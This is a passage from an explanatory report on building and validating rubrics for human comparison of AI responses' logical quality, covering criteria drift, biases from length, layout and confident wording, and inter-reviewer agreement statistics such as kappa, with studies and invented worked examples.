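Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also had to grade some outputs to work out their criteria. One participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to be consistent with earlier marks.

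The study was small, and participants judged single outputs of a simple task. Drift is probably more likely when reviewers compare two long arguments, because words like "sufficient" and "relevant" are harder to define than "proper noun", but the study didn't test this.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) later found a similar problem. People evaluated models' answers over several rounds, and their judgements drifted between rounds. Differences in interpretation remained even after the researchers simplified the task, and people sometimes gave the same score for different reasons.

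When reviewers apply a rubric on logical quality, their standard for judging qualifiers could drift. A reviewer might at first credit any cautious sentence but, twenty responses later, give no credit for empty hedges. Both standards are consistent with the question "Which response better qualifies its claims?", so early and late verdicts on this question would measure different things.

### Piloting and freezing a rubric

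Drift is useful while the designer is still writing the rubric, because it exposes vague wording. It does damage once the real judging has begun. A designer can separate the two stages:

1. Draft the criteria, then have reviewers apply them to a pilot set of responses that will not appear in the real comparison.
2. Ask reviewers to note every case where they hesitated, reinterpreted an item or saw a fault that no item covered.
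3. Revise the wording and judge the pilot pairs again, since the old verdicts may no longer fit.
4. Try the revised rubric on a new batch of pairs. If it needs more changes, repeat the process.
5. Freeze the wording, the examples and the answer options, and give the rubric a version number.

The pilot responses must be different from the ones being evaluated, because a designer who has seen the evaluated responses could write criteria that steer the verdicts. The pilot responses should also vary in quality and come from several models, so that reviewers see most kinds of fault before the criteria are frozen.

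Nobody has established how large a pilot should be. A participant in Shankar and colleagues' study said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first, which is a sensible but untested minimum.

During the pilot, reviewers can also rate the criteria. *EvalAgent* (2025) asked people whether each criterion obviously followed from the user's instruction and how important it was. A criterion was only "somewhat relevant" if failing it would not greatly affect the quality of the response. Low importance ratings would help a designer decide what to cut. A criterion that isn't obvious can still be valuable, such as a question about how new bus passengers used to travel, which doesn't follow directly from the free-bus query.

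If a serious problem appears after the freeze, the designer can change the rubric and have reviewers judge the affected pairs again. Verdicts from the two versions of the rubric should not go into the same ranking. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because new outputs keep revealing new problems. A rubric that worked for last year's models may therefore need another pilot before reviewers use it on this year's.

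With question-specific criteria, a designer can't pilot every item. The pilot can instead test the instructions for writing items, using a sample of queries.

### How many dimensions, and how much overlap?

No study has found the best number of dimensions for comparing logical quality. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two human-written items per query to 85.3% with eight, while adding model-written items had almost no effect. The items were narrow yes-or-no questions for a judge model, which doesn't get tired, so the result doesn't show that people should judge eight dimensions.

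A designer can justify each dimension by describing two responses that differ on it and on little else. Evidence and warrants pass this test because a response can have plenty of relevant data without explaining what follows from it. "Clear reasoning" and "sound argument" would probably fail it as separate dimensions.

Overlapping items count the same strength or fault more than once, and the way a designer divides the dimensions can change which response wins. Reviewers may also merge dimensions that the rubric separates, as the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* did when they reduced several criteria to a few broad impressions. A designer can look for these problems by planting a defect in one dimension of a pilot response. If removing a warrant also makes the response lose its lead on evidence, either the definitions overlap or the reviewers are not keeping the dimensions apart.

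### One question per item

An item that combines two questions has no right answer when each response does better on a different one. The sample item in Zhao and colleagues' instructions to the model has this fault. Reviewers have to pick the response that gives more specific evidence that a carbon tax reduces emissions and also explains how this evidence justifies the claim. If one response cites data from six countries without an explanation, and the other explains the mechanism well but cites only one country, reviewers could choose either.

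The item belongs to the evidence dimension, but its second half is about warrants. It would be better as two items:

- evidence: which response gives more specific and relevant evidence that a carbon tax reduces emissions?
- warrants: which response better explains why its evidence shows that the tax caused the reduction?

Zhang and colleagues' rule that each item must contain exactly one requirement would have prevented the problem.

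### Neutral wording

The criterion "Which response better recognises that free buses don't reduce traffic?" assumes the answer to the user's question. The question-specific item in the free-bus table asks why free fares "would, or would not" reduce traffic, so a response on either side can win. Examples need to be neutral too. They can describe one argument for free buses and one against, or use another topic.

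Direct evidence on wording comes from judge models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained software that predicted a judge model's pass-or-fail verdicts better than chance from the criteria, without the responses. This doesn't prove that the wording caused the verdicts, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

Bagaria and colleagues also reversed the meaning of criteria while keeping the responses the same. The judge's verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 17% of cases for one model's responses and 32% for another's. The judge was a small model from 2024, so current models may do much better. They did not test people, but a pilot easily could, by asking one group to choose the response that explains its evidence better and another group to choose the response that explains it worse. If both groups pick the same response,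 they are probably not answering the question.

### When to ask for the overall verdict

Zhao and colleagues asked for the overall verdict last, after the separate comparisons. Reviewers then have those comparisons in mind when they choose, and are less likely to rely on a first impression. Some of Shankar and colleagues' participants found it hard to remember every criterion while giving a single grade, and wanted the tool to ask about each one.

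Asking reviewers for the overall verdict first would record their preference before the rubric influences it. But they might then choose their verdicts on each dimension to fit that preference.

Zhao and colleagues did not compare the two orders, so the case for asking for the overall verdict last rests on these arguments. A designer could test both orders during the pilot by randomly assigning half the reviewers to each. If the order changes many verdicts, a separate group of reviewers could give the overall verdict without seeing the dimensions.

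## How length, layout, confidence and first impressions distort verdicts

Even with clear criteria, reviewers may react to something the rubric doesn't mention. For example, Response A to the free-bus query is short and confident. A reviewer who likes its tone might more readily believe that congestion will fall, and so prefer it on warrants even though it gives none.

Surface features such as length, headings and tone can affect a judgement of logic in several ways. Suppose reviewers prefer a longer version of Response B on warrants:

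- They may use length as a shortcut, assuming that a long answer must be well argued.
- The extra words may help them follow the argument, for example by stating how two sentences are connected.
- The longer version may contain a better argument, which they would have preferred at any length.

Reviewers may prefer a longer response for several reasons, and the only mistaken one is using length as a shortcut for judging quality. All of these reasons would make longer responses win more often, so a correlation between length and votes can't show whether reviewers judged badly.

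### Changing one feature at a time

An experiment that changes a response's surface but keeps its content can largely rule out a better argument as the reason people prefer one version. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A language model rewrote a response to have more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it again. People compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should have affected both. The researchers collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature.

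Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at ordinary preference data. When only one of two responses had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. In the rewritten pairs, people's choices were linked more strongly to lists and less strongly to jargon. So people's preference for lists can't be due only to better answers having more lists. Jargon may have been favored in the ordinary data partly because it appeared in better answers, although they also suggest that people notice a feature more when little else differs.

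On average, the five features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices in the rewritten pairs (−0.12), but the correlation was positive for a reward model trained on human preferences (0.36). So even a small human bias can matter if training makes it larger.

Participants in this experiment gave overall preferences, mostly on everyday questions, and did not judge logic separately. The experiment also can't show whether lists made the responses easier to read or only made them look organised.

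### Length on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards have many more votes but no controlled rewriting. Researchers can instead add length to the Bradley–Terry formula. If *d* is how much longer Response A is than Response B, on a standardised scale, and *k* is the effect of length, then:

probability that a voter prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a* − *k* × *d*))

Software estimates *k* and the models' scores together from all the votes. If *k* is positive, longer responses win more often than the models' scores alone would predict. *SciArena* (2025), which collects researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions, compares its own estimate with those from three public sites. The last column shows how often a response would win if it were one unit longer than its rival and otherwise equal.

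| Leaderboard | Effect of length (*k*) | Chance that the longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Search Arena | 0.33 | 58% |
| Vision Arena | 0.27 | 57% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56% |
| SciArena | 0.14 | 54% |

The effect of length also depends on the question. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on models that search the web. For prompts that asked only for a fact, *k* was 0.16, less than half its value for all prompts. Voters seem to want length for some purposes and not others, which a simple shortcut of favouring longer responses wouldn't explain.

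Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They controlled for which models wrote the responses, how the responses used citations, and how much of each response's content was missing from the other. With these controls, extra length had no significant effect (−1.2 percentage points for a typical difference in length), while extra content raised the chance of winning by 4.2 points. The original SciArena analysis had found a positive effect of length. The two analyses differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that longer responses contained more content and the researchers who voted wanted that content.

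Citations can also make an argument look better supported than it is. In Search Arena, irrelevant citations were linked with winning almost as strongly (0.273) as supporting ones (0.285). In SciArena, the link with winning was positive for supporting citations but negative for irrelevant ones. This may be because researchers check sources more carefully than the public does, though the two sites' questions also differ.

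### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression influences their judgement of each separate dimension. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found signs of it in an experiment with news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

One group of online workers marked whether each response contained any of ten kinds of error, including irrelevance, false facts and self-contradiction. A separate group rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 5, so searching for errors couldn't influence their ratings.

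As an attention check, the researchers sometimes swapped in a response that the same model had written for a different query. These responses were irrelevant, but no more likely than usual to contradict themselves. Workers still marked them as self-contradictory and factually wrong more often, even though the instructions asked them to judge each error separately and explained that a correct but irrelevant response should pass on both facts and contradiction.

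Hosking and colleagues suspect that the workers formed a bad first impression and then expected to find more errors. Some workers may also have misread "contradicts itself" as including contradictions with the query. Giving workers an example of each error could help prevent this misreading.

The workers who marked errors gave an overall score afterwards, and their scores followed the errors more closely than the other group's did. This suggests that an overall verdict depends more on the rubric when reviewers give the verdict last.

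### Confident wording and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and hid this instruction from the workers. The researchers checked a sample of the responses themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

| Tone | False facts: researchers | False facts: workers | Self-contradiction: researchers | Self-contradiction: workers |
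|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Normal | 20.3% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Assertive | 24.6% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.3% |

The workers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive responses, but the researchers found the most errors there, so confidence did not indicate accuracy here. The cautious responses had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

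Tone had no significant effect on how often workers marked self-contradictions, but only about 2% of the responses contained one, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The experiment shows that confident wording can hide factual errors, but not whether it also hides errors in logic.

### Do newer studies agree?

Hosking and colleagues tested models from 2023, such as Llama 2, on fairly simple tasks. A more recent paper, *Plausibility as Failure*, also found that people recognised fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible.

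*Label Over Logic?* has more direct evidence about reasoning. Its 505 participants rated the logic of the same news comments from 1 to 5. Some saw the comments labelled as human-written, some saw them labelled as AI-written, and some saw no label. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 with the human label, 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments got similar ratings in every group.

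A label saying who wrote a text is a clear example of a shortcut, because it can't improve an argument or make it easier to follow. People who were told that a human had written the comments, with or without help from AI, finished about three minutes sooner than the others, so they may have checked the reasoning less carefully.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people correcting labels suggested by an AI system did not form a strong, lasting impression of the system's accuracy from the first few items. This doesn't contradict the halo effect that Hosking and colleagues found, in which one judgement of a response influenced other judgements of the same response. None of these newer studies repeated the swapped-response test, so the size of the halo effect with current models is uncertain.

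### Testing judge models with altered reports

Zhao and colleagues ran two tests on a sample of 300 reports. Both tested judge models, not people.

In the first test, a language model introduced a defect in one dimension of a report. Two people accepted the altered version only if the defect stayed within that dimension, left the rest of the text nearly unchanged, and was noticeable without making the report absurd.

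In the second test, the model kept the claims and reasoning but changed one surface feature:

- length, by repeating points in different words;
- structure, by adding headings, numbers and signposts;
- caution, by adding hedges without new conditions;
- apparent evidence, by labelling existing statements as "evidence";
- causal wording, by adding words like "because" to links that the report already implied.

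The judge model then compared each altered report with the original. Zhao and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which is how often the alteration led the judge to a wrong verdict. A planted defect counts as a success if the judge prefers the damaged report or declares a tie on the damaged dimension. A surface change counts only if the judge prefers the altered report, because a tie is the correct verdict there.

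For planted defects, they also measured isolation, which is how well the judge confines its lower scores to the damaged dimension. A judge with low isolation detects a problem but lowers its scores on every dimension.

Added length misled judge models more consistently than any other surface change, and it also affected LogicJudge. On planted defects, o3 had the highest isolation on most dimensions, despite its trouble with warrants and local coherence. When it detected a fault, it usually recorded it under the right dimension. Qwen-3-Max was harder to mislead but had the lowest isolation overall, which looks like a halo effect.

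### The same tests with people

Response A to the free-bus query already contains a suitable defect, so it can serve as the damaged version. Changing its second fare figure from 20% to 8% gives the repaired version, which should win on consistency. The two should tie on most other dimensions, since both still lack a warrant for the claim about congestion.

Suppose 20 reviewers compare the two versions. On consistency, 12 prefer the repaired version, five call it a tie and three prefer the damaged one. Eight of the 20 therefore missed the defect, so its success rate is 40%. Of the 12 who caught it, nine call a tie on every other dimension, so isolation is 9 out of 12, or 75%. The other three also mark down the damaged version on task alignment, although the verdict is the same and in the same place in both versions.

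The defect may reasonably affect some scores on other dimensions. For example, a reviewer could argue that the contradictory figures also weaken the evidence that the city can afford free buses. The designer should therefore decide before the test which other dimensions the defect might affect.

Comparing two nearly identical texts is also too easy, because reviewers can simply look for the difference. In a more realistic test, one group would compare Response B with the repaired version of Response A, and another group would compare it with the damaged version. Here are some invented results:

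| Dimension | Reviewers who prefer B to the repaired version | Reviewers who prefer B to the damaged version |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 10% | 55% |
| Warrants | 70% | 72% |
| Task alignment | 20% | 38% |

The large rise on consistency means many reviewers noticed the contradiction. If the rise on task alignment is too large to be due to chance, it suggests a halo effect. This design needs more reviewers because the two groups may differ for other reasons.

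For a surface test, the designer could add the headings "Budget", "Traffic" and "Recommendation" to Response B and change nothing else. Twenty reviewers would then compare the two versions on warrants. If six prefer the version with headings, 13 declare a tie and one prefers the plain version, the success rate is 30%.

### What each remedy can fix

Swapping the order of the two responses helps counter a preference for whichever comes first. Zhao and colleagues counted a judge model's verdict as correct only if the model picked the right winner in both orders. A human reviewer would remember the first comparison, so it is better to vary the order between reviewers. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people compared responses labelled only A and B, with the order randomised for half of the assignments. Swapping can balance out the effect of position over many verdicts, but it can't correct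 a single verdict or remove the effects of length and tone.

Hiding model names takes little effort, and the results of *Label Over Logic?* are a good reason to do it. The judge models in that study gave similar ratings whatever the label, but other cues can affect models. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), naming a famous backer shifted a model's assessments of business plans by 12 to 13 percentage points. Even with names hidden, some reviewers may recognise a model by its style.

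Matching the length of two responses stops one from winning just because it is longer. This could matter a great deal, since length may account for about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for better responses in the study by Yang and colleagues. A designer can ask both models for 300 words, but the comparison then tests only how well they argue at that length. Trimming finished responses is riskier, because the designer could cut the warrant.

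Statistical adjustment can correct a ranking for the average effect of length without changing the responses. It can't show whether a particular reviewer was misled, and it may remove real quality differences if good reasoning takes more words. Adjustment may also change the ranking little. After Hou and colleagues controlled for length, content and citations, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the original SciArena ranking. A leaderboard could publish both rankings so that readers can see which models' positions depend on the adjustment.

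Warning raters about bias is the weakest remedy. The workers in Hosking and colleagues' study were biased despite instructions to keep the errors separate, and people show belief bias even when told to ignore what they believe. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction against length bias to their prompts, four judge models kept at least 97% of their decisions.

Reviewers may do better if they assess each response before comparing them. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this on judge models in *The Comparative Trap*, using both ordinary pairs and pairs in which the worse response was designed to look good. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini picked the better response.

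| Method | Deceptive pairs | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the responses directly | 68% | 67% |
| Score each response separately | 78% | 62% |
| Comment on each separately, then compare | 78% | 64% |

Direct comparison was worst on the deceptive pairs but best on the ordinary ones. The researchers also read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts from direct comparison. In 64, the judge model had correctly described the weakness of the response it chose.

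This study did not test people, but reviewers could use the same method with little effort. For the free-bus pair, they would then have noted the missing warrant in Response A before comparing the two responses.

For most projects, it makes sense to hide names, vary the order and have reviewers make separate notes. The designer can add surface changes to the pilot to see which features still affect the verdicts.

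### Should headings count?

Removing all headings and lists would give every response the same layout, but reviewers could then be judging a less coherent text than the one the user would receive. In a long report, a heading helps the reader find the recommendation, and a signpost such as "This matters only if drivers switch to the bus" can show how two paragraphs are connected.

The same objection applies to the surface test. One altered report about a board game had a longer heading and an added clause presenting the technical analysis as preparation for a later discussion of strategy and psychology. Zhao and colleagues would count a preference for the altered version as a mistake, but a reader could reasonably find it easier to follow.

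A rubric can keep the original layout and limit which scores it can affect. Headings can improve task alignment by making the verdict easier to find, or global coherence by showing what each part is for, and signposts can improve local coherence. Neither can supply missing evidence or resolve a contradiction between two figures, so if raters preferred the version with headings on evidence or consistency, that would be a warning sign that layout was influencing their scores.

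Designers can also measure whether the layout helps readers. One group would read a report with headings and another the same report without them, and both would find the verdict and write down what each section does. If the first group is faster or more accurate, the headings help people read. If it only rates the report higher, raters are probably using the headings as a shortcut for judging quality. Headings would be unlikely to help with either task in responses as short as the free-bus pair.

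## Agreement among reviewers

When reviewers reach different verdicts on the same pair of responses, one of them may have made a mistake, or the rubric may have let them judge different things. Researchers usually check a rubric's reliability by measuring how often reviewers agree, but the result depends heavily on the measure they choose.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is how often two reviewers give the same verdict. Three reviewers make three pairs. If two reviewers prefer Response B and the third declares a tie, only one of the three pairs agrees, so raw agreement on those two responses is 33%.

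Reviewers who answered at random would also match sometimes. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often reviewers give each verdict. Suppose they choose A 50% of the time, B 30% and a tie 20%. Two verdicts drawn at random in these proportions would match 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. If the reviewers actually match 80% of the time, kappa is (0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.68.

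### Agreement with and without a rubric

Zhao and colleagues had three trained reviewers compare the same 200 pairs of reports under three conditions: with no rubric, with general criteria for the eight dimensions, and with criteria written for each pair. The table shows how much they agreed on the overall verdict. The last column gives chance agreement, calculated from the kappa formula.

| Criteria | Raw agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
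|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| General | 78.73% | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Pair-specific | 81.70% | 0.71 | 0.37 |

Kappa nearly doubled with general criteria, although raw agreement rose by less than nine points. Kappa rose this much because chance agreement fell sharply, which means the reviewers changed how often they used each answer.

If reviewers choose A, B and tie equally often, chance agreement is 0.33, so the mix of answers was fairly even with either set of criteria. Chance agreement of 0.53 requires a much less even mix. Reviewers may have given one answer about 70% of the time, or they may have almost never declared a tie. Zhao and colleagues don't publish the mix, so both are possible.

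Roughly half of the rise in kappa from 0.37 to 0.67 comes from a changed mix of labels, which lowered chance agreement from 0.53 to 0.36. With raw agreement held at 70.11%, that drop alone raises kappa to 0.54, which is 55% of the way to 0.67. If the change in raw agreement is applied first, the drop in chance agreement accounts for 40% of the rise.

The rubric may well have caused that change, for example by making reviewers more willing to declare a tie. But raw agreement is a better measure of the practical benefit. Two reviewers disagreed on 30% of pairs without a rubric and on 21% with general criteria.

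The further gain from pair-specific criteria is small enough that a different sample of 200 pairs might not have shown it. The gain could also come from criteria that steer reviewers towards the same response.

Three reviewers are also a very small panel, and another three might have responded differently to the rubric. Zhao and colleagues don't report the order of the conditions. If the reviewers worked without a rubric first and with pair-specific criteria last, some of the gain could come from practice or from knowing the reports better.

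Three reviewers and 200 pairs give 600 comparisons between reviewers, but none of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number out of 600. Some verdicts may be missing, or the researchers may have averaged the results in another way.

### Agreement on each dimension

The reviewers also gave a verdict on each dimension in the two conditions that had a rubric.

| Dimension | Kappa, general criteria | Kappa, pair-specific criteria |
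|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Global coherence | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Internal consistency | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Concept introduction | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Local coherence | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Evidence | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Warrants | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qualifiers and counterpoints | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Reviewers agree far less on consistency than on any other criterion. This is surprising, because judging whether a report gives two different figures for the same thing seems much less subjective than judging whether its evidence is sufficient.

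One possible explanation is that contradictions are rare. Suppose two reviewers compare 100 pairs of reports on consistency. Both declare a tie on 88 pairs, and both choose A on two. On the other ten, one reviewer chooses A and the other declares a tie, with each choosing A on five of the ten.

The two reviewers give the same verdict on 90 of 100 comparisons, so their raw agreement is 90%. But each declares a tie 93% of the time and chooses A the other 7%, so chance agreement is 0.93² + 0.07² = 87%, and kappa is about 0.23. If the 90 matching verdicts were 45 ties and 45 choices of A, kappa would be 0.80 with the same raw agreement. Statisticians call this lowering of kappa when one verdict is much more common than the others the prevalence problem.

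Zhao and colleagues don't report raw agreement or the number of ties for each dimension, so this explanation is a conjecture about their reviewers. Another possible explanation is that the reviewers caught different contradictions, since readers often miss them. Both explanations could be true.

### Is a low kappa misleading?

*TS-Skill* (2026) provides a real example of the prevalence problem. Ten reviewers checked model-written questions about charts, with six to ten of them checking each question. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

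| Model that wrote the questions | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.9% | 0.246 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 91.5% | 0.107 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.7% | −0.011 |

Alpha was lower for better questions because the reviewers accepted nearly all of them. The researchers say the last figure should not be read as low agreement.

The reviewers agreed that most questions were good, but they rarely agreed on which were bad. When one reviewer rejected a GPT-5.4 question, another rejected the same question only about 6% of the time. Reviewers rejected about 4% of these questions overall, so knowing that one reviewer had rejected a question was almost no help in predicting whether another would.

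The same is true of the invented example. At least one reviewer saw a contradiction in 12 pairs, but both saw one in only two of them. If the purpose is to find contradictory reports, the low kappa is a good reason to doubt the reviewers' labels.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a different measure, AC1, which is less sensitive to how common each answer is. In the invented example, AC1 would be about 0.89, which is close to raw agreement, but readers couldn't tell from it that there were ten pairs on which only one reviewer saw a problem. No single number is enough here, so researchers should publish raw agreement, kappa and a count of every combination of answers.

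### Larger studies of research reports

Lv and colleagues used a much larger sample of 5,651 pairs of research reports, with at least three experts judging each pair. The experts chose the report they preferred overall and could not declare a tie. Raw agreement was 71.4% and kappa was 0.428 (95% confidence interval 0.412 to 0.444). The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was higher for law (0.503) and science and technology (0.476) than for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348).

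The raw agreement is almost the same as Zhao and colleagues found without a rubric. But Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports on each query, which made their comparisons harder. The difference between 71.4% and the 81.70% with pair-specific criteria therefore does not measure what a rubric adds.

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well a model trained on these verdicts could predict them. Whether they are right depends on why the experts disagree. Two simple explanations fit the figures equally well:

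- Every pair has a better report, and each expert has an 83% chance of choosing it. A model that always knew the better report would match the majority of three experts 92% of the time.
- All experts agree on 43% of the pairs, and the other reports are so close that each expert is in effect tossing a coin. No model could then match the majority more than about 71% of the time.

Under both explanations, three experts would all agree on about 57% of pairs. A researcher could tell the explanations apart by asking new experts to judge the pairs on which the first three split two to one. The new experts would agree with the original majority about 71% of the time under the first explanation and 50% under the second.

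Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found lower agreement when ties were possible. Five experts ranked computer science reports in sets of three, with two experts judging each set. The two agreed on 55.0% of pairs of reports. The researchers say agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for pairs where one expert chose a tie and the other had a preference. But half credit for every disagreement would raise agreement only to 77.5%, so the 82.9% figure probably gives those pairs full credit. If so, the experts preferred opposite reports in about 17% of pairs.

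In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas gave exactly the same verdict only 44.0% of the time but avoided opposite verdicts 90.0% of the time. Reporting only one of these figures can make the same reviewers look very reliable or very unreliable.

Agreement also depends on which responses are compared. Hwang and colleagues found much higher agreement when they compared only a strong, a medium and a weak system than when they compared six systems, several of which were similar in quality. A designer could therefore raise the agreement figure by including some very poor responses.

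### Does the same reviewer agree with themselves?

In a retest, the same person judges the same pair again later. If their verdict changes, differences between people can't be the cause.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to a query of their own, one that used personal information about them and one that did not. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

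| First verdict | Same response preferred again |
|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Some of the other 24 verdicts may have changed to ties rather than reversed. Strong preferences seem more stable, but the samples are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. The participants were judging which response they would rather receive, which is a more personal question than whether an argument has a warrant. Nobody has run the same retest with a rubric for logical quality.

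Reviewers can be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of responses and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. Each person's ratings were very stable, but the correlation between different people's ratings was 0.688 for the form of the responses and only 0.445 for their meaning.

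Retests take little work to add. If 5% of a reviewer's pairs are repeats from the previous week, the designer can compare how often reviewers disagree with themselves and with each other. If the two rates are similar, the reviewers may not have different standards.

### Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers can reach different verdicts for at least five reasons, and each leaves a different trace.

| Cause | Example from the free-bus pair | How to detect it |
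|---|---|---|
| Error | One reviewer doesn't notice that 8% became 20% | The reviewer changes the verdict on seeing the two sentences together |
| Unclear criteria | One reviewer counts every figure as evidence, and another counts only figures about traffic | Their written reasons define the dimension differently |
| Ambiguous query | One assumes the city wants less traffic, and another that it wants to help people on low incomes | They write down different versions of the question |
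| Different weights | Both find Response A more direct and Response B better argued, but they choose different winners | Their verdicts match on the dimensions but not overall |
| Unstable preference | A reviewer chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday | The designer repeats the pair |

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why people disagree in two large collections of verdicts, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. People clearly disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded what might have divided people. A pair could have several causes. The table shows the main ones, apart from disputes over refusals.

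| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much knowledge the response assumes | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences between people rather than carelessness. The evidence is indirect, since they inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the people who voted. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes of a given disagreement (kappa of 0.59 for one collection and 0.58 for the other).

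A rubric for logical quality should remove some of these causes of disagreement. Reviewers are not supposed to consider length, layout or taste, and the designer can specify in advance how to interpret the query and who the intended reader is. Errors in the responses would still cause disagreement, because reviewers can miss them or disagree about how serious they are.

Criteria are often unclear. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis by Ruan and colleagues in which 77% of human evaluation guidelines had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an edge case they didn't cover.

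In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts scored several qualities of each report and also ranked the reports overall, which made it easy to see that they weighted the qualities differently. One expert's rankings mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another expert gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Defining these qualities more precisely would not have made the two experts agree on a winner.

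Sometimes a single rater causes low agreement. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people graded students' written answers, and agreement on some criteria was extremely low. Comparing the raters two at a time showed that one rater's grades often differed systematically from another's, which an average over the whole panel would have hidden.

Whether reviewers disagree about a pair of responses can depend on the rating method, so disagreement alone doesn't justify discarding the pair as ambiguous. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs. The same two students judged each pair twice, once by scoring the responses separately and once by comparing them. Agreement about which response was better was similar for both methods (kappas of 0.38 and 0.40), but the items with the largest disagreements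 under each method overlapped by only 25%.

Two students per pair are too few to identify ambiguous pairs reliably, so some of the mismatch is probably noise. Still, reviewers may disagree on a pair under one procedure but not another, so a designer should try clearer instructions before discarding the pair.

### Preferences that form during the rating

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish four kinds of answer:

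- a non-attitude, when a person has no view but answers anyway;
- a constructed preference, when a person forms a view on the spot from whatever they happen to notice;
- a measurement artefact, when the answer results from a confusing task or careless reading;
- a genuine preference, which stays fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings.

Some people rated exactly the same prompt and response more than once. One person gave a model's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers suggest that this person saw the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

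Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points and classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases they selected, so they don't show how common such answers are overall. The ratings were also of single responses, often on subjects where values matter. The researchers expect preferences to be more stable when one of two responses is clearly better.

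Constructed preferences are the more serious concern for logical quality. A reviewer who first notices how direct Response A is may prefer it overall, but the same reviewer might choose Response B after first noticing that A's argument lacks a warrant. This is another reason to ask for the overall verdict last.

### Training and calibration

Training reviewers can correct misunderstandings of the criteria, but it doesn't always produce good agreement. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), trainee linguists spent a semester learning to label evaluative language, with homework and group discussions. They still agreed too little for the researchers to train software on their labels. The researchers partly blame the study's design, and none of the trainees was a native speaker of English, the language of the texts.

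Calibration is a shorter exercise in which reviewers judge the same examples, discuss their differences and try again. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes a version with seven people, who also compared their answers with those of three experts. The second round should use new pairs of responses, because reviewers who see the same ones again may remember what the group decided.

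A better test of the rubric is whether people who missed the discussions about it can use it. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, two people labelled a pilot set and experts revised the guidelines until agreement was stable. Two newcomers then used the finished rubric on 30 conversations. Their agreement was 0.9 on the logic score and 0.78 on the realism score. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the written rubric worked without the discussions.

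For the free-bus pair, reviewers could settle during calibration whether "evidence" includes figures unrelated to traffic. The designer should then add the decision to the rubric so that the next group of reviewers can apply it too.

### Adjudication

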